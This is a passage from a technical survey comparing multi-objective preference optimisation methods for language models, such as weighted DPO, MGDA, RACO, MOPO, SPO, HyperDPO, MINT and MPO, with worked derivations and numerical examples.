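Unlike MODPO, it needs no first stage of reward modelling.

A still simpler method is to include the trade-off in the preference labels. If every answer has a numerical score on each objective, one can add up each answer's scores, label the answer with the higher total as preferred, and run single-objective DPO. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) uses this method as a baseline on UltraFeedback, where each answer has four scores from 1 to 5.

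Summed labels record only which total is higher. An answer with scores (5, 5, 4, 4) beats one with (5, 5, 5, 2) by 18 to 17, and DPO treats this the same as a win by 18 to 6. Separate labels distinguish the two cases. In the first, two objectives tie and the other two disagree, so with equal weights their losses push the model equally in opposite directions. In the second, at least three of the four objectives must favour the same answer.

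### The target of DPO loss weighting

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences (2025)* describes DPO as a search for the policy whose induced reward, β times the log-ratio, best fits the observed preferences. With loss weighting, those preferences are a mixture of labels from several objectives, and the reward that best fits the mixture is generally not the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards.

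Suppose that all objectives label the same pair, and let $\Delta_i=r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)$ be the true reward gap on objective $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ of that objective's labels favours $y_1$. If the model's log-ratio gap between the two answers is $h$, the average weighted loss on the pair is

$$\sum_i w_i\big[-\sigma(\Delta_i)\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-\sigma(\Delta_i))\log\sigma(-\beta h)\big]=-\bar p\,\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

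with $\bar p=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma(\Delta_i)$. This is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair on which a share $\bar p$ of annotators choose $y_1$, and it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=\bar p$. Writing $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the inverse of σ, the two methods' targets are

$$\beta h_{\mathrm{LW}}=\mathrm{logit}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\sigma(\Delta_i)\Big),\qquad \beta h_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i.$$

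MODPO averages reward gaps, whereas loss weighting averages choice probabilities and converts the result back into a gap. For small gaps the two targets are nearly equal, because $\sigma(\Delta)\approx\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{4}$ and $\mathrm{logit}(\frac12+\varepsilon)\approx4\varepsilon$, so converting to probabilities and back barely changes the average. For large gaps with opposite signs, the targets are far apart, as these examples with β = 0.1 illustrate.

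| Reward gaps | Weights | Target log-ratio gap, loss weighting | Target log-ratio gap, MODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| (4, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 26 | 30 |
| (4, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 10 |
| (10, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.4 | 40 |
| (6, −2) | (0.3, 0.7) | −4.8 | 4 |

Loss weighting works like a vote, so once nearly everyone who judges by objective 1 prefers $y_1$, widening the reward gap further has almost no effect. This is why the target barely changes between the third and fourth rows. In the last row, the two methods favour different answers.

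The right target depends on what the rewards and weights represent. If a reward gap of 4 matters twice as much as a gap of 2, averaging the gaps makes sense. If the objectives stand for groups of people and the weights for their sizes, a vote is easier to defend. Loss weighting also does not depend on the scale of a reward model, because it doesn't use one. But scoring models by their average reward measures MODPO's target, which puts loss weighting at a disadvantage. This may explain part of MODPO's lead in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who scored models this way. Their own explanation for part of the lead may also be true: loss weighting has to learn from two noisy datasets at once, while MODPO learns one objective at a time.

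With three or more answers per prompt, the pairwise targets of loss weighting can also contradict one another. Suppose answer A leads B by (4, −2) and B leads C by the same amount, so that A leads C by (8, −4). With equal weights, the target gaps in implicit reward are 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C, and only 0.035 for A over C. No reward function fits all three, because the first two gaps would have to add up to the third. The DPO solution is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs, as in the misspecified case that Gopalan and colleagues analysed, although here the language model is unrestricted. If the three pairs are equally frequent, A's lead over B is 0.08 instead of 0.20. UltraFeedback has six possible pairs per prompt, which gives many opportunities for such contradictions.

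The calculation also changes when the objectives label different pairs, as in HH-RLHF. On a pair with only a helpfulness label, the loss is lowest when the model matches the full helpfulness gap, whatever the weight on helpfulness. For an unrestricted model, the weights would therefore not affect the optimum. They matter in practice only because all the pairs share one network, which cannot fit each pair independently.

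### Opposite labels mean opposite gradients

Most datasets have one label per objective on each pair. Suppose objective 1 prefers $y_1$ and objective 2 prefers $y_2$. Their losses on the pair are $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ and $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$, and the gradients with respect to the network's parameters are

$$\nabla\ell_1=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla h,\qquad \nabla\ell_2=+\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)\,\nabla h.$$

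Both gradients are multiples of the same vector $\nabla h$ with opposite signs, so the angle between them is exactly 180 degrees for any network, any β and any stage of training. As $h$ rises, loss 1 always falls and loss 2 always rises, so no change to the network, large or small, can improve both on this pair. The weighted loss is lowest at $h=\mathrm{logit}(w_1)/\beta$, which is zero for equal weights and about 14 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at β = 0.1.

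Pairs on which the objectives disagree are common. Chen and colleagues built 92,858 training examples from Reddit summaries. One objective was quality, as judged by humans, and the other was brevity, where the shorter summary wins. The two objectives had opposite winners in 60% of the examples.

A joint improvement must therefore come from elsewhere in the data, such as pairs on which the labels agree or a trade between several conflicting pairs. Chen and colleagues give an example of such a trade with two prompts, each with a pair of answers that the two objectives label in opposite ways. The model starts with no preference on prompt 1 and a preference on prompt 2 that matches objective 2's label. Objective 1's loss is steep on prompt 2, so a small shift towards objective 1's label there lowers its loss a lot and raises objective 2's loss only a little. If the model also shifts equally towards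 objective 2's label on prompt 1, both average losses fall. Every method claimed to resolve gradient conflict depends on such opportunities.

### Weights that change during training

Vári-Kakas and colleagues give two reasons for replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones. The first is that a fixed weighted sum misses solutions in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. For an unrestricted model, however, neither the front of average rewards nor the front of DPO losses has such parts. The DPO front has none because $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ is convex in $h$ and averages of convex functions are convex. The second reason is more practical, since nobody knows the right weights in advance and poor ones can let training improve an easy objective at the expense of a hard one.

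GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever objective has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed it for classifiers that do well on average and badly on a rare group, such as blond men in a collection of celebrity photographs. It minimises the worst group's loss, $\min_\theta\max_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. In the online algorithm that *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)* sets out, each step draws one group at random, multiplies its weight by the exponential of its loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step in proportion to the new weight. Vári-Kakas and colleagues treat each objective as a group and update all the weights at every step:

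$$c_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{c_i\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_i}}{\sum_j c_j\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_j}},$$

where η sets how quickly the weights react.

Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO can be useless for a network large enough to fit all its training data, because when every loss is near zero, so is the worst one. On the celebrity photographs, test accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and GroupDRO. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit, it was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with GroupDRO. Opposite labels also prevent a perfect fit in DPO, since the two losses on a conflicting pair always sum to at least $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. GroupDRO therefore has much more to balance where labels conflict than where they agree.

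A high DPO loss may also just result from noisy labels. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair for one objective and 90 to 10 for the other, even a model that matches these shares perfectly has losses of about 0.67 and 0.33. At η = 0.1, the value that Vári-Kakas and colleagues use, GroupDRO multiplies the noisier objective's relative weight by about 32 every 100 steps, although the model has nothing left to learn from it. They argue that losses are comparable across objectives because all of them use the DPO formula, but losses in the same units can still have different minimums.

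*AMoPO* adapts its weights to the model's confidence instead. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. For each quality $k$, such as helpfulness or correctness, a template adds the quality and a score to the prompt, giving $x_k^*$. Write $a_k(y)$ for the average log-probability per token of answer $y$ under that prompt. The loss is

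$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_k(y_w)-a_k(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

To set $\alpha_k$, the algorithm computes the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the probabilities that the model gives to the answers' tokens under prompt $x_k^*$. For each $k$, it draws a number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, then applies a softmax across the draws. Qualities with higher mean probabilities tend to get more weight. GroupDRO does nearly the reverse, giving more weight to the objective on which the model performs worst.

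The adaptation is probably slight, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and a softmax over such a narrow range stays close to equal weights. Mean probabilities of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 give weights of about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 before the random draw. Token probabilities vary widely within an answer, so the draw is likely to add more variation than the differences in confidence do. In an ablation, sampled weights beat fixed equal ones by 0.9, 0.3 and 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 at three model sizes. The ablation did not test random weights unrelated to confidence, which could have separated the effect of confidence from that of randomness. *AMoPO* lists its assumption of a normal distribution as a limitation, since it may not suit every quality.

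The printed loss also uses the same winner and loser for every quality and varies only the prompt, so its terms never require opposite rankings of the same pair. Even if each quality had its own labels, an unrestricted model could learn one ranking for the helpfulness prompt and another for the correctness prompt, and the weights would not affect its optimum. The derivation that connects DPO and MODPO to a KL-penalised reward does not apply to this loss because it has no reference model.

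### MGDA and its repairs

Loss values and confidence scores say nothing about whether two gradients conflict. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, works with the gradients themselves. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks that learn several tasks at once. With $g_i=\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$, it looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

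$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_m\ge 0}\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,g_i\Big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i c_i=1.$$

Call the solution $d$. If $d$ is not zero, a small step against it lowers every loss. The reason is geometric: were some $g_i\cdot d$ smaller than $\|d\|^2$, moving $d$ slightly towards $g_i$ would make it shorter, and $d$ is already the shortest. If $d$ is zero, no direction improves all the losses to first order, and the point is Pareto stationary (also called Pareto critical). With two objectives the solution is

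$$c_1=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, with $c_2=1-c_1$.

For $g_1=(4,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, the plain average is $(1.5,0.5)$. A step against it raises the second loss because the larger gradient dominates. MGDA uses the weights $c_1=0.23$ and $c_2=0.77$, which give $d=(0.15,0.77)$, and both losses fall at the same rate. On a single pair with opposite labels, the shortest weighted average is zero from the start, so MGDA would not train the model at all.

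These guarantees require a separate backward pass for each objective, and each gradient has to stay in memory until the step is complete. At two bytes per number, that is 8 gigabytes per objective for a model with four billion trainable parameters. Sener and Koltun describe a method that needs only one backward pass, but it requires a shared encoder with a separate output module for each task, which an ordinary language model lacks. The remaining work is computing the products between gradients and solving for the coefficients. Vári-Kakas and colleagues report that this was negligible with four objectives, but it grows with the square of the number of objectives.

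A more serious drawback is that MGDA takes no account of the user's weights. It can stop at any Pareto stationary point, and which one depends largely on where training began. It also favours small gradients. Vári-Kakas and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem in two variables:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\theta_1^2+(\theta_2-1)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_2=20\big[\exp\big((\|\theta\|^2-1)^2\big)-1\big].$$

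The second loss is a steep valley whose floor is the unit circle, and both losses are zero at (0, 1). MGDA soon reaches the circle, where $\nabla\mathcal{L}_2$ vanishes. The shortest weighted average of the gradients then puts almost all its weight on $\mathcal{L}_2$, which is already minimised, and training stalls. This point is Pareto stationary but not Pareto optimal, since (0, 1) is better on $\mathcal{L}_1$ and no worse on $\mathcal{L}_2$.

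Normalised MGDA divides each gradient by its length before finding the shortest weighted average, so a gradient no longer gets more weight for being small. With two objectives, the resulting step always bisects the angle between the gradients. Because normalisation discards the gradients' sizes, the method gives the same priority to a nearly finished objective as to one that has barely improved.

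MGDA-Decoupled, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose as a remedy, divides each gradient by its loss instead:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_m\ge 0}\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i c_i=1.$$

It then applies the coefficients to the original gradients, giving the update $\sum_i c_i g_i$. The ratio $\mathcal{L}_i/\|g_i\|$ is a rough estimate of the distance to an objective's optimum, and objectives that seem further from their optimum get more weight. In the two-variable problem, with the Adam optimiser at a single learning rate, MGDA-Decoupled got within 0.01 of the solution in 265 steps. The normalised version took 319 steps, GroupDRO 823 and equal fixed weights 1,201. Because the two losses share an optimum, the problem involves no trade-off and tests only speed on an awkward surface.

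The distance estimate assumes that each loss can fall to about zero, which is impossible when preference labels are noisy or conflicting. The decoupling also gives up MGDA's main guarantee. For the earlier gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), with losses of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4. The update then steps against (2, 0.4) and raises the second loss even faster than equal weights would. In general, the method is guaranteed to find a shared descent direction only when the losses are equal, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as finding one. The losses are equal at the start of DPO training, when each is $\log 2$ and MGDA-Decoupled coincides with plain MGDA. Once they differ, the method may worsen the objective with the lower loss.

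### Conflict-averse gradient descent and RACO

Of the gradient methods so far, none lets a user ask for 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, comes closer by starting from the average gradient $g_0$ and allowing only a limited correction. Each step solves

$$\max_{d}\;\min_i\; g_i\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|,$$

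and moves the parameters against $d$. Among all vectors within a certain distance of $g_0$, it picks the one that does most for whichever objective would gain least. When $c=0$ this is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows it approaches MGDA. If $c$ is below 1, $d$ can never point away from $g_0$, so small enough steps always lower the average loss, and the method converges to a stationary point of that loss.

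Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO), which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies this idea to DPO losses. It replaces the average gradient with the user-weighted gradient and adds a clipping step. The inputs are the weights $w$, the radius $c$ ($0 \le c < 1$) and a step size $\eta$. Each training iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw a minibatch of preference pairs.
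2. Compute each objective's DPO loss on the minibatch and its gradient $g_i$.
3. Form the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$. DPO loss weighting would take its step here.
4. Find the correction coefficients $p$, which are non-negative and sum to one, by minimising $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$. With two objectives, this comes down to solving a quadratic equation and comparing its roots with the endpoints 0 and 1.
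5. Clip each coefficient to the user's weight: $\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$.
6. Form the clipped mixture $\tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_i g_i$.
7. Add it to the weighted gradient at a fixed length: $G_0=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$. If $\tilde G$ is zero, use $g_0$ alone.
8. Update the parameters: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,G_0$.

The worst-case rule in step 4 often gives most of the correction to an objective the user cares little about, and clipping reduces that objective's share. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) and correction coefficients of (0.3, 0.7), clipping produces (0.3, 0.2). Chen and colleagues' claim that no objective then counts for more than its assigned importance is true of the coefficients, but step 7 rescales the mixture, and the second objective's share of it is 40%, down from 70% but still twice its weight.

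RACO comes with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 assumes that the gradients change smoothly, with $\ell_w$ as the bound on how fast the weighted gradient can change, and that η is at most $1/\ell_w$. Any limit point of training is then a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w$. If $L_0$ is the weighted loss at the start, the smallest squared length of the weighted gradient over the first $T$ steps is at most

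$$\frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{L_0}{\eta T}.$$

Limit points are also Pareto critical, but this follows from the first property alone. If some direction lowered every loss to first order, it would also lower their weighted sum to first order, which is impossible at a critical point of that sum. Plain DPO loss weighting has the same guarantee because it is RACO with $c=0$. The bound is tightest at $c=0$ and 2.8 times as large at $c=0.8$, the value Chen and colleagues use for some of their models.

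By Theorem 3.2, clipping with two objectives never weakens the guaranteed decrease in $\mathcal{L}_w$ per step, and usually strengthens it. The comparison is with unclipped CAGrad, so it gives no reason to prefer RACO to a plain weighted loss.

### What advantage can remain

If RACO and DPO loss weighting can reach the same end points, any advantage must come from the path to them or from conditions outside the theorem. The example with two fully conflicting prompts helps to separate these two explanations. Chen and colleagues set the weights to 0.05 and 0.95 and report the losses after 100 steps of each method. For data like these, plain loss weighting with weight $w_1$ reaches its minimum when the two losses are $-\log w_1$ and $-\log(1-w_1)$, so we can calculate which weight would have led it to each result.

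| Method | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Weighted loss | Weight $w_1$ with this optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

To the precision reported, all three results lie on the same Pareto front. Correcting the gradient moved the model along the front, as a larger $w_1$ would have, but did not move the front outwards. With enough further steps, all three runs would converge to the optimum for a weight of 0.05. Plain gradient descent is already close to it, since its weighted loss and the lowest possible weighted loss are both about 0.20.

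In the first step of the same example, unclipped CAGrad lowers both losses, from 1.41 and 0.41 to 1.39 and 0.39. With clipping, the loss on objective 1 rises to 1.51, compared with 1.47 under plain gradient descent, while the weighted loss falls to 0.39, the lowest of the three methods. The clipped correction points almost the same way as $g_0$, so its main effect is to lengthen the step. A plain gradient step 1.8 times as long also brings the weighted loss to 0.39. Readers comparing the methods at one shared learning rate could therefore mistake a longer step for a better direction, although optimisers such as Adam, which rescale their steps, would largely remove the effect.

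A genuine advantage is more plausible for real networks, because their losses are not convex in the parameters. Two methods that both converge to critical points of $\mathcal{L}_w$ may find different ones, and one of these may be better on every objective. Plain gradient descent may also get stuck. On a test surface with a steep valley, Liu and colleagues found that it stalled from two of five starting points, bouncing between the valley walls, while CAGrad reached the Pareto set from all five. Whether such valleys occur in DPO training of a pretrained model is an empirical question.

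Early stopping also matters because, as with MODPO, a flexible network trained on pairs with one-sided labels has no finite optimum, and in practice people stop training after an epoch or two. At that point, a method that protects the low-weight objective early in training may have found a better compromise, or it may only have reached a different point on the same front. Running plain loss weighting at several other weights would distinguish these two cases.

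Chen and colleagues state that their proof covers only exact gradients and that they have no theorem for the minibatch gradients the algorithm uses. At a critical point of $\mathcal{L}_w$, the weighted gradient of a minibatch is zero on average but rarely zero for any given minibatch. The correction has length $c\,\|g_0\|$, so it doesn't vanish, and if the clipped mixture tends to point in one direction, the corrections add up. RACO may then drift away from the critical point and settle at a trade-off that the theorem doesn't describe.

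## Theory of constrained, steerable and merged models

Weights are an awkward way to state priorities. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean to a user. New weights also require another training run with most of the methods above. Several methods therefore change something other than the weighting of the loss.

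### Minimum levels instead of weights

MOPO, the method of Agnihotri and colleagues, maximises one primary objective and requires a minimum level on each of the others. Write $P_k(x,y)$ for the probability that answer $y$ wins on objective $k$ against an answer from a fixed comparison model. With objective 1 as the primary one, MOPO solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[P_1(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[P_k(x,y)]\ge b_k\;\text{ for }k=2,\dots,m.$$

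Each floor $b_k$ gets a multiplier $\lambda_k\ge 0$, which rises while the model falls short of the floor and drops to zero when the floor makes no difference. The optimal model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{P_1(x,y)+\sum_{k\ge2}\lambda_k P_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a shoplifting plan wins 80% of comparisons on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, while a refusal wins 50% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0, the formula multiplies the odds of the plan over the refusal by 20. At λ = 1 it leaves them unchanged, and at λ = 2 it divides them by 20.

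The exponent is a weighted sum of win rates. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on a single combined reward cannot recover the whole Pareto front. For an unrestricted model, however, every solution to their problem is also the optimum of some weighted sum. In practice, their method differs because the user sets a minimum level of performance and training finds the weight.

The floor also applies only to an average over prompts. The three models from the earlier example have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the floor on average harmlessness is 3 and the KL penalty is negligible, the best policy uses the first model for 70% of prompts and the last for 30%. This policy averages (7, 3), but 70% of its answers score zero on harmlessness.

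To train on a fixed dataset, MOPO computes the ratio $\rho=\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each answer and minimises $-\mathbb{E}[\rho(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, so the model imitates answers in proportion to their ratios. It does not use the DPO loss. The calculation needs a label for every objective on every pair and assumes that the answers come from the reference model. A floor that holds on the training data may fail elsewhere, so MOPO applies it to the lowest average that could result if the distribution of answers shifted by at most ε in KL divergence.

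The constrained problem in the published derivation omits the condition that the ratios must average one over the reference model's answers. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0, an answer that wins half its comparisons gets a ratio of about 55, so the model appears to meet any floor and the multipliers stay at zero. Normalising the ratios before checking the floors would fix this, and the code may already do so.

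Because the attainable floors aren't known in advance, MOPO resets each floor every $t_0$ steps to a fixed fraction of the level the model had reached $t_0$ steps earlier, and makes that earlier model the new reference. Resetting the floors weakens the guarantee. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model's win rate is always exactly at its floor, it can fall from 60% to 21% in ten resets. The moving reference also lets the model move further from its starting point than one would expect from β alone.

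### Adding one objective at a time

Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO) also starts from constraints, but trains on one objective per round. Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, begin with ordinary DPO on the first objective, which turns the starting model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second round maximises the second reward while keeping the model near $\pi_1$ and the first reward above a threshold. Its solution is

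$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where α is the multiplier for the threshold. No separate reward model is necessary, because the first round supplies $R_1=\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for $R_2$ and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_2}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_1}-\alpha\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)\right],$$

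where Δ means the value for $y_w$ minus the value for $y_l$. This is the MODPO loss with the first-round model in two roles, as margin reward model and as reference model. Later rounds subtract similar terms for all earlier rounds, and since the earlier models no longer change, their log-ratios need computing only once.

The threshold does not appear in the loss. Lou and colleagues normally fix α by hand, at 0.1 in most experiments, so nothing guarantees a particular level of the first reward. They also describe a variant that adjusts α during training to keep the reward near a chosen threshold.

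Since $\pi_1$ is itself proportional to $\pi_0\exp(R_1/\beta)$, the second-round solution can also be written as

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

So even with α = 0, which is plain DPO in two rounds, the ideal model gives both objectives equal weight, because the KL penalty towards $\pi_1$ preserves the first round. A positive α gives the earlier objective more weight. With four rounds at α = 0.1, the effective weights are in the ratio 1.3 to 1.2 to 1.1 to 1. At a fixed β, a later objective can never outweigh an earlier one.

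Real training runs behave differently. When Lou and colleagues trained a 7B model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, raising α from 0 to 0.05 increased its score from a helpfulness reward model from 1.42 to 6.53 and lowered its harmlessness score from 2.29 to 1.30. A change in relative weight from 1 to 1.05 cannot explain such a large gain in helpfulness. They attribute it to overfitting, and their refusal tests are good evidence for this. They had added unhelpful refusals to the training data, and without the margin the model refused between 30% and 63% of 200 safe questions, depending on the epoch. With the margin it refused none. SPO's benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from the second round of training doing less damage, an effect that the formula for an ideal model does not describe.

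### One model for all weights

A model that takes the objective weights as an input can serve many trade-offs after a single training run. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), which gives the model these weights as ordinary text.

1. Draw a weight vector at random and round it to one decimal place.
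2. Write the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two answers from the current model.
4. Score both answers with one reward model per objective, using the original prompt without the weights.
5. Compute each answer's weighted sum of scores and label the higher one as preferred.
6. Take an ordinary DPO step on the pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

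The same two answers can get opposite labels under different weights. If one scores (0.9, 0.2) and the other (0.4, 0.8), the first has the higher weighted score at weights of (0.8, 0.2), with 0.76 against 0.48, but the lower one at (0.2, 0.8), with 0.34 against 0.72. The label switches at a weight of about 0.55 on the first objective. As with MODPO, the rewards need comparable scales, so Gupta and colleagues rescale theirs to roughly between 0 and 1.

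The labels are deterministic, so a lead of 0.01 in weighted score counts as much as a lead of 0.8, and DPO's optimum is no longer the KL-penalised optimum of MORLHF. The two would match if the algorithm drew each label at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability for the weighted score gap. With deterministic labels, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows. An unrestricted model would therefore end up giving only the answer with the highest weighted score, whatever the value of β, and would never give a compromise that no weighted sum selects.

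The method also assumes that one network can learn the right behaviour for every weight vector, but the network can fail to learn part of the range. Gupta and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 1 all weight vectors are equally likely, while lower values favour extreme weights and higher values favour equal ones. On HH-RLHF, a low α produced a model that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On Reddit TL;DR, a high α made answers cluster around one point on the front. They chose α = 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for Reddit TL;DR. A good α depends on the dataset, and finding it may take several runs, which reduces the compute saved by training only one model.

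Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *HyperDPO*, an October 2024 preprint, avoid both reward models and new samples. They train on fixed preference data with randomly drawn weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta,w;\mathcal{D}_i)+\gamma\,G_w(\theta)\right].$$

The first part of the training objective weights the DPO losses by a weight vector $w$, which the model also takes as an input. The paper calls such a model a hypernetwork. An optional penalty $G_w$, which depends on the angle between $w$ and the vector of losses, is meant to spread the solutions out and reach concave parts of the front. For language models, the method converts the weights into a mask on a learned prefix, a set of trainable vectors in front of the prompt, so the network's architecture stays the same. For rankings of more than two answers, it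 replaces the DPO loss with a listwise version that reduces to the DPO loss for pairs.

Without the penalty, an unrestricted model can solve the problem separately for each weight vector, so HyperDPO has the same ideal front as DPO loss weighting. HyperDPO also shares that method's peculiarities, such as averaging choice probabilities instead of rewards.

HyperDPO allows one more adjustment after training. Because the optimal log-ratio is the reward divided by β, multiplying β by a factor $c$ divides every log-ratio by $c$:

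$$\log\pi_{c\beta}(y\mid x)=\Big(1-\frac1c\Big)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac1c\log\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

Setting $c=2$ reduces a log-ratio gap of 10 to 5, as if training had used twice the KL penalty. Values of $c$ below 1 extrapolate beyond the trained model and magnify its errors. The rule works for any DPO model, with one objective or several, but it is exact only if the model has reached its optimum.

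### Choosing pairs by the worst objective

*MINT* (August 2026) changes only the preference pairs and keeps the DPO loss and the model's inputs the same. For each turn of a conversation, it samples eight candidate answers from the reference model, and a frozen language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on every objective. To make the candidates differ, some prompts ask the model to focus on the task and others on rapport, but these instructions are left out during training.

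In MINT, the chosen answer is the candidate whose lowest score is highest, and the rejected answer is the one whose lowest score is lowest. The higher total breaks ties. MINT discards the pair if the lowest scores of the chosen and rejected answers differ by less than a margin, set to 0.25 in the experiments. Suppose four candidates score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). MINT chooses the second and rejects the third, whereas selection by the average would choose the first and reject the last.

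Both rules belong to the family of power means, which for two scores $a$ and $b$ is

$$M_p(a,b)=\Big(\tfrac12(a^p+b^p)\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the average, as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean $\sqrt{ab}$, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum of the two scores. In the example, the geometric mean also favours (0.6, 0.5) over (0.9, 0.3), by 0.55 to 0.52, so a milder rule than the minimum would have made the same choice.

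*MINT* describes the rejected candidate as the most lopsided one, which is often but not always true. For example, a candidate with scores of (0.1, 0.1) is balanced but would lose to all four. The rule applies to each answer separately, unlike a floor on averages. A model that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has balanced averages, but each of its answers has a lowest score of zero.

MINT requires scores that are directly comparable across objectives. If the judge scores one objective more harshly, that objective will nearly always have the lowest score, and MINT will in effect train on it alone. In *MINT*, the judge's scores for practical help tended to fall in a narrow band, and the prompt includes three worked examples to counteract this. MINT also has no weights to set, so a user who cares more about one objective would have to rescale the scores.

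### Mixing finished models

If developers already have one DPO model per objective, they can combine them without further training. Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, multiplies the models' probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^m\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}.$$

Each $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$ and the weights sum to one, so the product is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\sum_k w_k r_k/\beta)$, the optimum of MORLHF. An answer is unlikely under the product if either model gives it a very low probability. Suppose the plan and the refusal are the only possible answers, and the helpful model gives the plan with a probability of 90% and the harmless model with 1%. With equal weights, the product gives the plan with a probability of 23%, compared with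 45.5% if one of the two models were chosen at random.

The formula requires the same reference model and the same β throughout, and every single-objective model must have reached its optimum. DPO models trained on one-sided labels never reach theirs. A model that has trained for longer than the others has larger log-ratios, so it gets more influence than its weight implies.

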